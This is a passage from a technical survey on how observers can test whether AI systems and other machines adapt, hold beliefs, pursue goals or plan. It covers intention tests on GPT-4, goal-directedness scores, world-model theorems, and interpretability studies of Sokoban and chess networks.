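A deployed language model can learn from its *context*, its input text, which may include instructions and the results of its earlier actions. It therefore does not fit neatly into the division between training and a fixed policy, even if its weights never change. MacDermott and colleagues class language models among the systems that learn from others, partly because users can teach them things in a prompt.

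*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) compares language-model agents that learn from context with a version that does not adapt. Learning from context raised the success rate, left fewer attempts unfinished on every benchmark, and reduced the number of steps the agents took as they worked through a series of tasks, but it made wrong submissions more common on two of the benchmarks. Behavior can therefore change a good deal while the weights stay the same. However, improvement over a series of tasks does not show that an agent notices when a familiar action has a new effect.

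*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests something closer to the reversed ice. It studies a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. The network was trained on individual rules of movement, then tested on new combinations of two rules. Its accuracy rose from 31.6 percent with no examples in its context to 69.3 percent with 256, although its weights stayed fixed. In another task, where the same action produced a different force than in training, accuracy rose from 11.7 to 32.9 percent, and the system also reached its goals more often with 256 examples than with none. It still made some basic mistakes. For example, when a new rule made a gate block sideways movement, it often predicted movement straight through the gate.

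Whether such a model has changed its policy depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps the entire context to the next output, it stays fixed as long as the weights do. If it is the rule the model follows in one round of a task, it can change as results from earlier rounds build up in the context. The second definition is more useful for detection because it treats the model like the mouse, whose habits may change even if its way of learning stays the same.

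A deployed model may still adapt even if its weights are fixed. A test for adaptation has to change what the model's actions do, let the model see the results over several rounds, and keep those results in its context. Observers should also repeat the test with an empty context, since a model that adapts within one conversation may go back to its old behavior in the next.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

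An experimenter can also guarantee an action's suspected purpose in advance, instead of changing what the action does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this idea to define intention. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

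Ward and colleagues applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the far right of the level. Agents trained on the normal game kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of them. Guaranteeing that they could get the coin did not change their behavior, so getting it was not, on its own, their reason for running right. Agents trained with coins in many different places changed course, so they passed the test. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, though, both kinds of agent had fixed policies after training, because a fixed policy can still respond to a coin in a new place, as the second kind did.

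Ward and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user said that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

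A third example produced a result that Ward and colleagues consider naive. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. A simpler explanation is that the added sentence revealed what the text was about, or made the user seem more dangerous. Adding a sentence to a prompt rarely changes just one thing, so an experimenter should guarantee the same outcome in several ways and check whether the response stays the same.

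### Unable, or not trying

A system that fails to adapt may have no goal, or may have one but lack the ability to adapt. Everitt and colleagues separate ability from effort with the score described earlier, which compares a language model's results with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. They gave models four tasks with three, four or five blocks and separately tested the abilities each task required.

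| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement as above, then build it | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
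| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at first | All five |

The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and ability test, and used 10,000 simulations to calculate how well the model could have done. Blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and measurements were typically off by 10 percent of the block's height. If one block is 8 centimetres tall and another 8.5, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging nine measurements of each reduces this to about one in ten.

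Every model took fewer measurements per block when height estimation was only one step in a larger task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It did not take them, and it built towers that were not the best possible.

Plan and Execute resembles the mouse's icy floor, because the researchers replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones. They also added irrelevant Wikipedia text to a fifth of the updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly when building was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not complete the full task perfectly either, but they scored very highly because they built as well during it as they did when building was their only task.

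To test whether longer conversations caused the drop in performance, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the work themselves, so length was not the main cause.

The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a model with a low score may still be pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurement. A model that takes one measurement and moves on may be pursuing speed effectively.

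The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell once it reached a certain height. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher scores were also more willing to rebuild it. But the main analysis left out runs that exceeded a step limit, usually around 100. Most of these runs came from smaller models, so leaving them out may have made those models look better than they were. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so these results from early 2025 are weak evidence about current models. Arghal and colleagues took a similar precaution in their 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B, testing its basic abilities first because repeated failure may reflect inability rather than the lack of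 a goal.

### Testing a market that is still running

The two petrol stations at the crossroads easily meet one of the method's requirements, because they will probably notice from their sales if drivers become more sensitive to price. A price-comparison app could cause this change, and a regulator could then watch whether the stations set new prices.

But the app would also let each station see the other's price cuts sooner. This could make cutting prices less attractive, since the other station could match a cut before it won many customers. Because the app changes both how drivers respond and what the stations know, it may push prices in opposite directions and hide a real response, as with the mouse.

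The first algorithm also requires the regulator to hold one station's pricing rule fixed while testing the other's. In a live market, both stations adapt at once. If the first station cuts its price, it may be responding to drivers or to the second station. The regulator would have to wait for both to settle, but oil prices, wages and traffic will change in the meantime, and the regulator can't repeat the same month with only the app removed.

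A pricing rule is harder to measure than a price because the regulator sees only what a station charges under the conditions that occur, not what it would charge if demand halved or its rival closed. Creating those conditions on purpose could leave drivers paying too much or put a station out of business. A station that knows about the test might also change its prices to influence the regulator, and its prices would then have an effect that the regulator did not intend to study.

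If software sets the prices, the regulator could run copies of it with simulated drivers. The regulator could then repeat trials, keep one program fixed and create extreme conditions without harming anyone. The results would apply to the real crossroads only if the simulated drivers responded to prices much as real ones do and the stations' owners did not override the software.

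## Whether a system's internal state can be read as beliefs

A regulator with a copy of a petrol station's pricing software can inspect its internal state as well as run it. Suppose the program stores a single number that rises after a busy day and falls after a quiet one. The regulator might call this number the program's belief about demand. Several researchers have worked out when such a reading is consistent for systems without a brain or language. Others have asked when a system's success proves that it has information about the world, which is a much stronger claim.

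### A counter that tracks a coin

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine that has a set of possible states and moves between them as inputs arrive. An *interpretation map* assigns each state a probability distribution over something the machine cannot observe directly. The observer also supplies a model of how this hidden thing produces the inputs. The reading is consistent if the machine's changes of state match Bayes' rule. When the hidden thing stays fixed, this means

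ψ(h | new state) = ψ(h | old state) · φ(s | h) / Σ_h′ ψ(h′ | old state) · φ(s | h′)

Here ψ is the interpretation map, *h* is a hypothesis about the hidden thing, and φ(s | h) is the model's probability of input *s* if *h* is true. A *reasoner* is a machine together with a consistent reading.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only *k*, the number of heads it has received minus the number of tails. An observer can read it as working out which of two coins is producing the flips, one that lands heads three-quarters of the time or one that lands heads a quarter of the time. The map is

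P(heads-biased coin | k) = 3^k / (1 + 3^k)

With a lead of one head, the probability is 75 percent. If the next flip is heads, applying Bayes' rule to 0.75 × 0.75 and 0.25 × 0.25 gives 90 percent, the same figure the formula gives for a lead of two.

| Heads minus tails | Belief if the coins land heads 75% or 25% of the time | Belief if they land heads 60% or 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 40% |
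| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 4 | 99% | 84% |

The last column is as consistent as the middle one, and nothing inside the counter favors either. The observer could also say that the counter is predicting rain from a signal that is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could settle which reading is correct.

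The beliefs can also be false. If heads and tails alternate forever, starting with heads, the counter's belief moves back and forth between 50 and 75 percent. Under this reading, the counter treats the flips as independent, so its belief never reflects the pattern.

Still, the machine's workings rule out some readings. A counter that stores heads and tails separately, starting each count at one, can be read as estimating the bias of an unknown coin. After seven heads and three tails, its counts are 8 and 4, and its estimate is 8/12, or two-thirds. The simpler counter cannot be read this way, because it is in the same state after those ten flips as after four heads in a row, when the estimate should be five-sixths.

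Random errors rule out many more readings. Suppose a machine can jump from any state to any other whatever the input, even if most jumps are very rare. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief after each input, so every state that might come next must carry that same belief. The only consistent readings then give all states the same belief. An exact test could therefore reject a good but slightly unreliable counter, and Virgo and colleagues left approximate versions for later work. The test can also be too lenient, because Bayes' rule doesn't define a new belief after an input that has zero probability under the model. If such an input arrives, the machine can do anything and still pass.

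### Adding a goal

Under these readings, the coin counter has beliefs but takes no actions based on them. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extended the idea to machines with outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only indirect signs of the state of the world and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A machine counts as solving one if its states can be read as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule and its output in each state is the best action given that belief. Biehl and Virgo proved that such machines exist by building one from a problem with a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability of one of two hidden conditions, and its output switches at 0.1188.

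Biehl and Virgo ask whether attributing beliefs and goals to a system is consistent with how the system works, and the observer must already know those workings in full. They do not ask, as Dennett would, whether the attribution helps to predict the system.

This leaves a good deal of freedom. Suppose the coin counter calls "heads" when its lead is two or more and "tails" otherwise. Perhaps it considers the two coins equally likely at first but treats a wrong call of "heads" as five times as bad as a wrong call of "tails". It then needs odds above 5 to 1 to call "heads", and the odds are 3 to 1 at a lead of one and 9 to 1 at a lead of two. Or perhaps it treats both mistakes alike but starts out thinking the tails-biased coin six times as likely. The odds are then 1 to 2 at a lead of one and 3 to 2 at a lead of two, so it switches at the same point. The machine's workings are the same under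 both readings, so they cannot show whether it is cautious about calling "heads" or started out expecting the tails-biased coin. The reward can't settle this either, because it exists only in the observer's description and the machine never receives it.

### Beliefs and goals from behavior alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) and its more technical companion paper leave out the system's internal state and assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, including any randomness in its responses. The observer then imagines a *teleo-environment*, an environment that also produces a success signal the system cannot see. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a better chance of success there, the observer may treat the system as believing it is in that environment and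 wanting that success, regardless of what environment it is really in.

McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer who can attribute beliefs to a system now can also attribute updated beliefs after its next action and input. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the attributed belief assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, so they call it *value-laden filtering*. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first move succeeds 90 percent of the time and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y, which looks identical. Succeeding on the second move requires action A in room X and action B in room Y. The system should choose B, because if it is in room X, it has already succeeded. An observer who inferred its belief from this choice would conclude that it believes it is in room Y, which is true only one time in ten. Changing the goal so that only the first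 success counts restores ordinary updating.

McGregor and colleagues also use this framework to prove that deterministic policies, and only those, can be uniquely optimal. They treat a random policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, the policies in it are optimal too, which means the mixture is not uniquely optimal. A random policy can still be optimal, for example in an environment where success is impossible and every policy is equally good. To show that any deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal, they imagine an environment in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from that policy. This is a version of the tailored utility function, with a tailored belief added.

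The result changes when memory is limited. The example is based on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Always turning off and always driving on both fail. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other memoryless rule does as well. Random behavior can be a good way to pursue a goal, so an observer should not take it as a sign that there is no goal.

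McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework lacks a way to judge which of the many permissible readings is better. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on memory and computation, which they have only begun to study.

### Good regulators and doorstops

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Their proof shows only that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state by a fixed rule, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, so the proof doesn't show that a working thermostat has to contain a model of its room.

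*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different theorem with a similar slogan. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as success. The regulator is good if some of these combinations form a *regulating set*, which the coupled system never leaves once inside.

Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off at 21 degrees, switches on at 19, and stays as it is at 20. The good set is every combination of thermostat state and temperature in which the temperature is from 19 to 21. If the thermostat starts on at 19 degrees, the system cycles through four combinations that form a regulating set: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

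The observer finds the thermostat's beliefs by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states in this set. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21. These beliefs are lists of possibilities, without probabilities. They update correctly. If the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 20 or 21. A reading of 21 rules out 20, and the thermostat switches off, a state whose list includes 21. The off state does not record that the temperature is exactly 21, but the theorem allows this loss of information.

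The proof generalizes this example. A set is regulating only if the system always moves from one combination in the set to another in the set. Equivalently, the new list of possibilities must include every environment state that could have followed from the old list, given the action and the input. So every good regulator has a model in this sense, without further assumptions about how it works.

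The model may be trivial, however. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and so always believes that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Likewise, the constant heater that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees in steady freezing weather has one unchanging belief, that the temperature is in that range. A detective, by contrast, could not solve a case without changing their beliefs with each clue.

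That a system "has a model" is therefore weak evidence that it is an optimizer, since a doorstop has one too. It is somewhat better evidence if the system's beliefs change with its state, but this is also true of the coin counter, which doesn't pursue any goal.

Engineers have their own version of the claim, the *internal model principle*, which holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that cancels out disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined a version in which the controller can observe the whole system it controls and always eventually brings it to the target. They found one of the remaining assumptions hard to justify. In this version, a model is a simplified copy whose states change in step with the original. They proved that such a model can always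 be read as a Bayesian reasoner, but one that learns nothing from its inputs, much as a tide clock stays in step with the sea without receiving any information from it.

### When success requires knowledge

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent keeps its *regret* low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policy contains an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the highest it could have achieved. If the regret is zero, the model is exact. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

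The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a firm can set a high price, which earns 10 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, or a low price, which earns 6 either way. The high price is better if the chance of strong demand is above 60 percent. An experimenter wants to find out what the firm's behavior implies about that chance, *p*. The experimenter announces that roadworks will make demand weak with probability *q*, and raises *q* until the firm switches to the low price. If it switches at *q* = 0.25, then

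(1 − 0.25) · p = 0.6, so p = 0.8

The experimenter then closes a nearby factory and repeats the test. The firm now charges the low price from the start, so the experimenter instead guarantees strong demand with a gradually increasing probability. If the firm switches to the high price when that probability reaches 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.6 and *p* is 0.5. The firm's choices therefore show that closing the factory lowers the chance of strong demand from 80 percent to 50, even if nobody at the firm ever wrote this down.

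A firm that makes small mistakes reveals less. If its regret can be as high as 0.5, a switch at *q* = 0.25 shows only that *p* was between about 0.73 and 0.87. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

The assumptions are demanding. The model must include all common causes of its variables. The agent must cope with changes to every variable and with random mixtures of those changes. It may know which change has occurred, but it cannot retrain. The environment must matter to the decision, but the decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. Richens and Everitt expect that this last restriction could be dropped, because it mainly simplifies the proof. The result also has rare exceptions, in which effects cancel out exactly.

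Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. Under the theorem, a system must have causal knowledge to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes. This conclusion does not apply to the thermostat, because it adjusts to changes in the weather but not to a rewired heater.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent must see all of it. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state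 to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mouse on the icy floor, *P* is 0.75. If the mouse can handle goals with 100 sub-goals and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.065. With 1,000 sub-goals it is at most 0.02.

The mouse's first action commits it to one of two goals, which are to land on the intended side at most *k* times in 100 attempts or to do so more than *k* times. The observer varies *k* and again looks for the point where the choice switches. If the mouse lands where it intends three-quarters of the time, it will choose "more than *k*" while *k* is small and switch at about 75. Most methods for finding a network's world model use probes to read its internal activity, but this one requires only the mouse's choices, so it would work even if the network's weights were secret.

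Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their environment. Randomizing makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn about its environment.

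Richens and colleagues proved, however, that even a perfect agent's policy need not put any limit on these probabilities if the agent cares only about the next step. A system that works by quick reflexes can therefore do its job without the knowledge that long plans require.

These theorems show that the information is present in the policy, but not that the system uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal would also contain it. The theorems show that competence implies knowledge, but they do not show that a system with knowledge has a goal. A weather model may predict storms very well without trying to cause any. Since the observer must know the goal in advance or be able to set it, the proofs cannot be used to discover a goal that nobody has thought of.

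### A market in rain

Suppose a program runs a market in a contract that pays 1 euro if it rains on Saturday. When purchases exceed sales by *k*, it charges 3^k / (1 + 3^k) euros. This is the same rule as the coin counter's, with purchases as heads and sales as tails. An observer can consistently read the price as the program's belief about rain, given a model in which purchases make up three-quarters of trades if rain is coming and a quarter if it is not. None of the traders needs to share that belief. A farmer who expects a dry Saturday but buys two contracts as insurance pushes the price from 50 cents to 90.

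A price is harder to interpret as a belief in an ordinary market, where no single program sets it. The next price may depend on unfilled orders and on what traders remember, so the observer has to include these in the market's state. The price must also be able to both rise and fall, because under Bayes' rule the current probability of a fixed event is the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is under the model. A price that would rise whatever news arrived could not be a consistent belief about Saturday's rain, unless the model ruled out some of that news as impossible. A price that passes these checks can count as a belief only under the observer's chosen model, and that belief belongs to the whole market, just as the rat's learned connection between lever and food belongs to the whole rat.

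The observer would need a theorem like Richens and Everitt's to claim that a market knows something about the real world, and markets fit that theorem's assumptions badly. Nobody can say with confidence what a market's goal is, and prices change how much people buy. A regulator with copies of the two petrol stations' software could get closer by changing the simulated drivers and giving the programs data on what had changed. If the two programs kept their combined profit near its maximum across a wide range of these changes, that would suggest that their joint pricing rule contained causal knowledge about drivers. The theorem would still not prove it, because the stations' prices affect what drivers do. Any such knowledge would also belong to the pair, and neither program would have to contain all of it.

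## Looking for learned optimizers inside trained networks

The theorems about world models do not show whether a network plans, so researchers have to examine how it chooses its actions. The most detailed results come from networks that play games, where anyone can check what a good plan would be.

### Why reading a plan is not enough

Researchers usually begin by training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the network's future actions, they edit that activity and see whether the network behaves as if it had a different plan. They then try to work out how the network builds its plan and why it keeps one plan and drops another.

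A probe can succeed even if the network has no plan. Suppose a box stands in a corridor with a target at the far end. Anyone who sees the board can guess which way the box will go, so a probe could predict the direction from activity that represents only the board. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board, or on a network with random weights. Habits also make future actions predictable. A mouse that always turns right will turn right at the next corner, and a probe might detect this habit in its brain. A probe may also find information that has no effect on what the network does.

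Editing the activity addresses the last problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It never saw a board, but probes could read the position of every piece from its activity. When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This shows that the network used a model of the present position. To find a plan, researchers have to read and edit a network's representation of future states in the same way.

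### Sokoban and extra time to think

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on Sokoban by trial, error and reward, without giving them a model of the rules or a planning procedure. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers for nearby squares. The best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of ordinary levels it had not seen before.

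Guez and colleagues then made the trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave them more time to compute but no new information. The DRC networks' success rate rose by about 5 percent, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra time should help a planner more than a network that only matches positions to moves. But the researchers chose to judge planning by behavior alone, and the delay could have helped for another reason, such as letting the network's activity settle. The result now matters mainly because it led later researchers to look inside the networks.

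Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and tested several probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They graded each probe's predictions with an F1 score, which falls with false alarms and missed cases and is 100 if there are none. They then edited the network's activity to change the probe's reading, and counted how often the network's next action changed to match the new reading.

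| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Which way each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the player will walk | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was a fairly good predictor, but editing what it read hardly ever changed the network's behavior. Only edits based on the probe for box movements had a strong effect. Some of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted an edit as successful if any of them worked without causing such a dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. The box-movement probe also predicted over 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

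The plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate while the network stood still, which helps to explain why the delay was useful. Without the delay, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it could solve only with extra time. The network had also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. At the start of these circles, its plans had an average F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at similar moments in other games, and they improved faster while it circled. When the researchers made the network wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

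An observer who saw only the moves would probably count the circling as a mistake. If the goal was to finish quickly, a prediction-based measure such as MEG would give the network a lower score for circling. Looking inside the network shows that most of these apparently wasted steps served the goal.

### Rewriting the plan

At about the same time, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) set three conditions for planning. The network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

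Bush and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to say, from the 32 numbers that the layer stores for a square, which way the next box to leave that square will go. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A second set of probes says from which direction the player will next enter the square. If *g* stands for the 32 numbers and *w* for the 32 weights that the probe uses for one of the answers, that answer's score is the sum of the products of matching numbers, *w · g*, and the probe gives the answer with the highest score. To edit the plan, the researchers added the weights to the network's activity:

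g′ = g + w

This raises the score for the chosen answer by *w · w*, which is always positive. They used it on levels designed with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow pointing toward the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with the weights of untrained, random probes.

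| Layer edited | Player took the long route | With random weights | Box took the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only part of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. This is much stronger evidence of a plan than a single changed move would be. The levels were simple, but Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on difficult ones in their 2024 study. Together, the two studies make a good case that the network acts on a plan.

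The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board and watched them change. Several paths grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, a pattern called bidirectional search. In some examples, a longer path replaced one that had a problem. But the researchers chose these examples by eye, and the pictures do not show what caused the plans to change.

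### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the network's weights. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, which are grids of numbers laid over the board. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels record the paths of the boxes or the player. For example, high activity on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3 percent.

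The weights show how activity spreads from square to square. The real network has several channels for each direction and extra machinery to control them, but a simplified rule for a corridor running from left to right captures the main idea:

R′(x) = R(x) + a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) − c · D(x) − W(x)

*R(x)* is how strongly the network favors pushing a box right from square *x*, and *R′(x)* is its value after one update. *D(x)* is the same for pushing down, and *W(x)* is positive if there is an obstacle. The network starts possible paths by activating squares next to boxes and targets. The term with *a* then extends a path forward from a box, and the term with *b* extends one backward from a target, until the two meet. Other weights let a path turn, but they are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.

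The same rule makes the network backtrack. If a path runs into a wall, *W* makes the activity there negative. The term with *b* then lowers the activity on the square before the wall, then on the square before that, until the path fades and another can take its place. To test this, the researchers changed the negative values to positive ones when part of a plan was about to fade. This stopped the fading 85 percent of the time in the channels that store long-term plans. The rate was 49 percent in the short-term channels, partly because negative values there have other uses.

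The term with *c* selects between paths. If pushing right and pushing down are both possible from a square, each suppresses the other, and the one with stronger activity stays active. When the researchers cut these connections in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The network can therefore propose paths, extend them, abandon those that fail and choose among those that remain. There is weaker evidence that it evaluates plans in the usual sense, by predicting how good each plan's result will be and choosing the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network was not searching in this sense. The 2025 study found that activity in the path channels functions partly as a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the winning path is usually the first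 to connect a box to a target, regardless of the reward the network would get for following it. The researchers also could not explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, and all four developed the same main mechanisms. Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers improve the original network. It had failed on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide because activity faded along the path. Making the weights that maintain and update the plan 20 percent stronger let it solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

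### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search program and studied the network alone, which picks a move after processing the board once.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network has to choose only the knight move, but if it looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece reaches h4 until two moves later.

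Jenner and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the changed board, then copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, copying the activity for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the most influential of the other squares would have lowered it only to about 37 percent. This comparison excludes the square they had changed and the destination of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons.

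The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. It is one of about 1.5 million similar connections, but removing it sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's next move after Black's reply with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

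These results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. They do not show that it does so in every position, or that it compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that the network represents alternatives. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak at that distance. The mechanism varied a good deal with the type of position. For example, the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved.

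Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can compute the right move and then play a different one. They read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final layer did not. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually made a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead still worked normally. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

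A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in these positions. After finding a search process in a network, a researcher still has to show that it controls the output.

### An optimization step inside a prompt

A network can also run an optimization that has nothing to do with choosing actions. Suppose a prompt contains pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3, and a language model has to supply the missing number. One way to do this is to fit a line y = wx to the pairs. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, starts with a guess for *w* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, a single step of size η gives

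w = (η/N) · Σ yᵢxᵢ

where *N* is the number of pairs. The prediction for a new number *x* is then

w · x = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can also compute this in a single layer. Its attention mechanism compares the new item with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier items, weighted by how well they match. In a simplified form of attention, xᵢx is the match and yᵢ is the information. With η = 0.4, the formula gives w = 2 and the correct prediction, 6.

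Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that trained transformers run an optimization process that reduces error on the examples in the prompt. If so, these networks are mesa-optimizers in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with that error as their objective.

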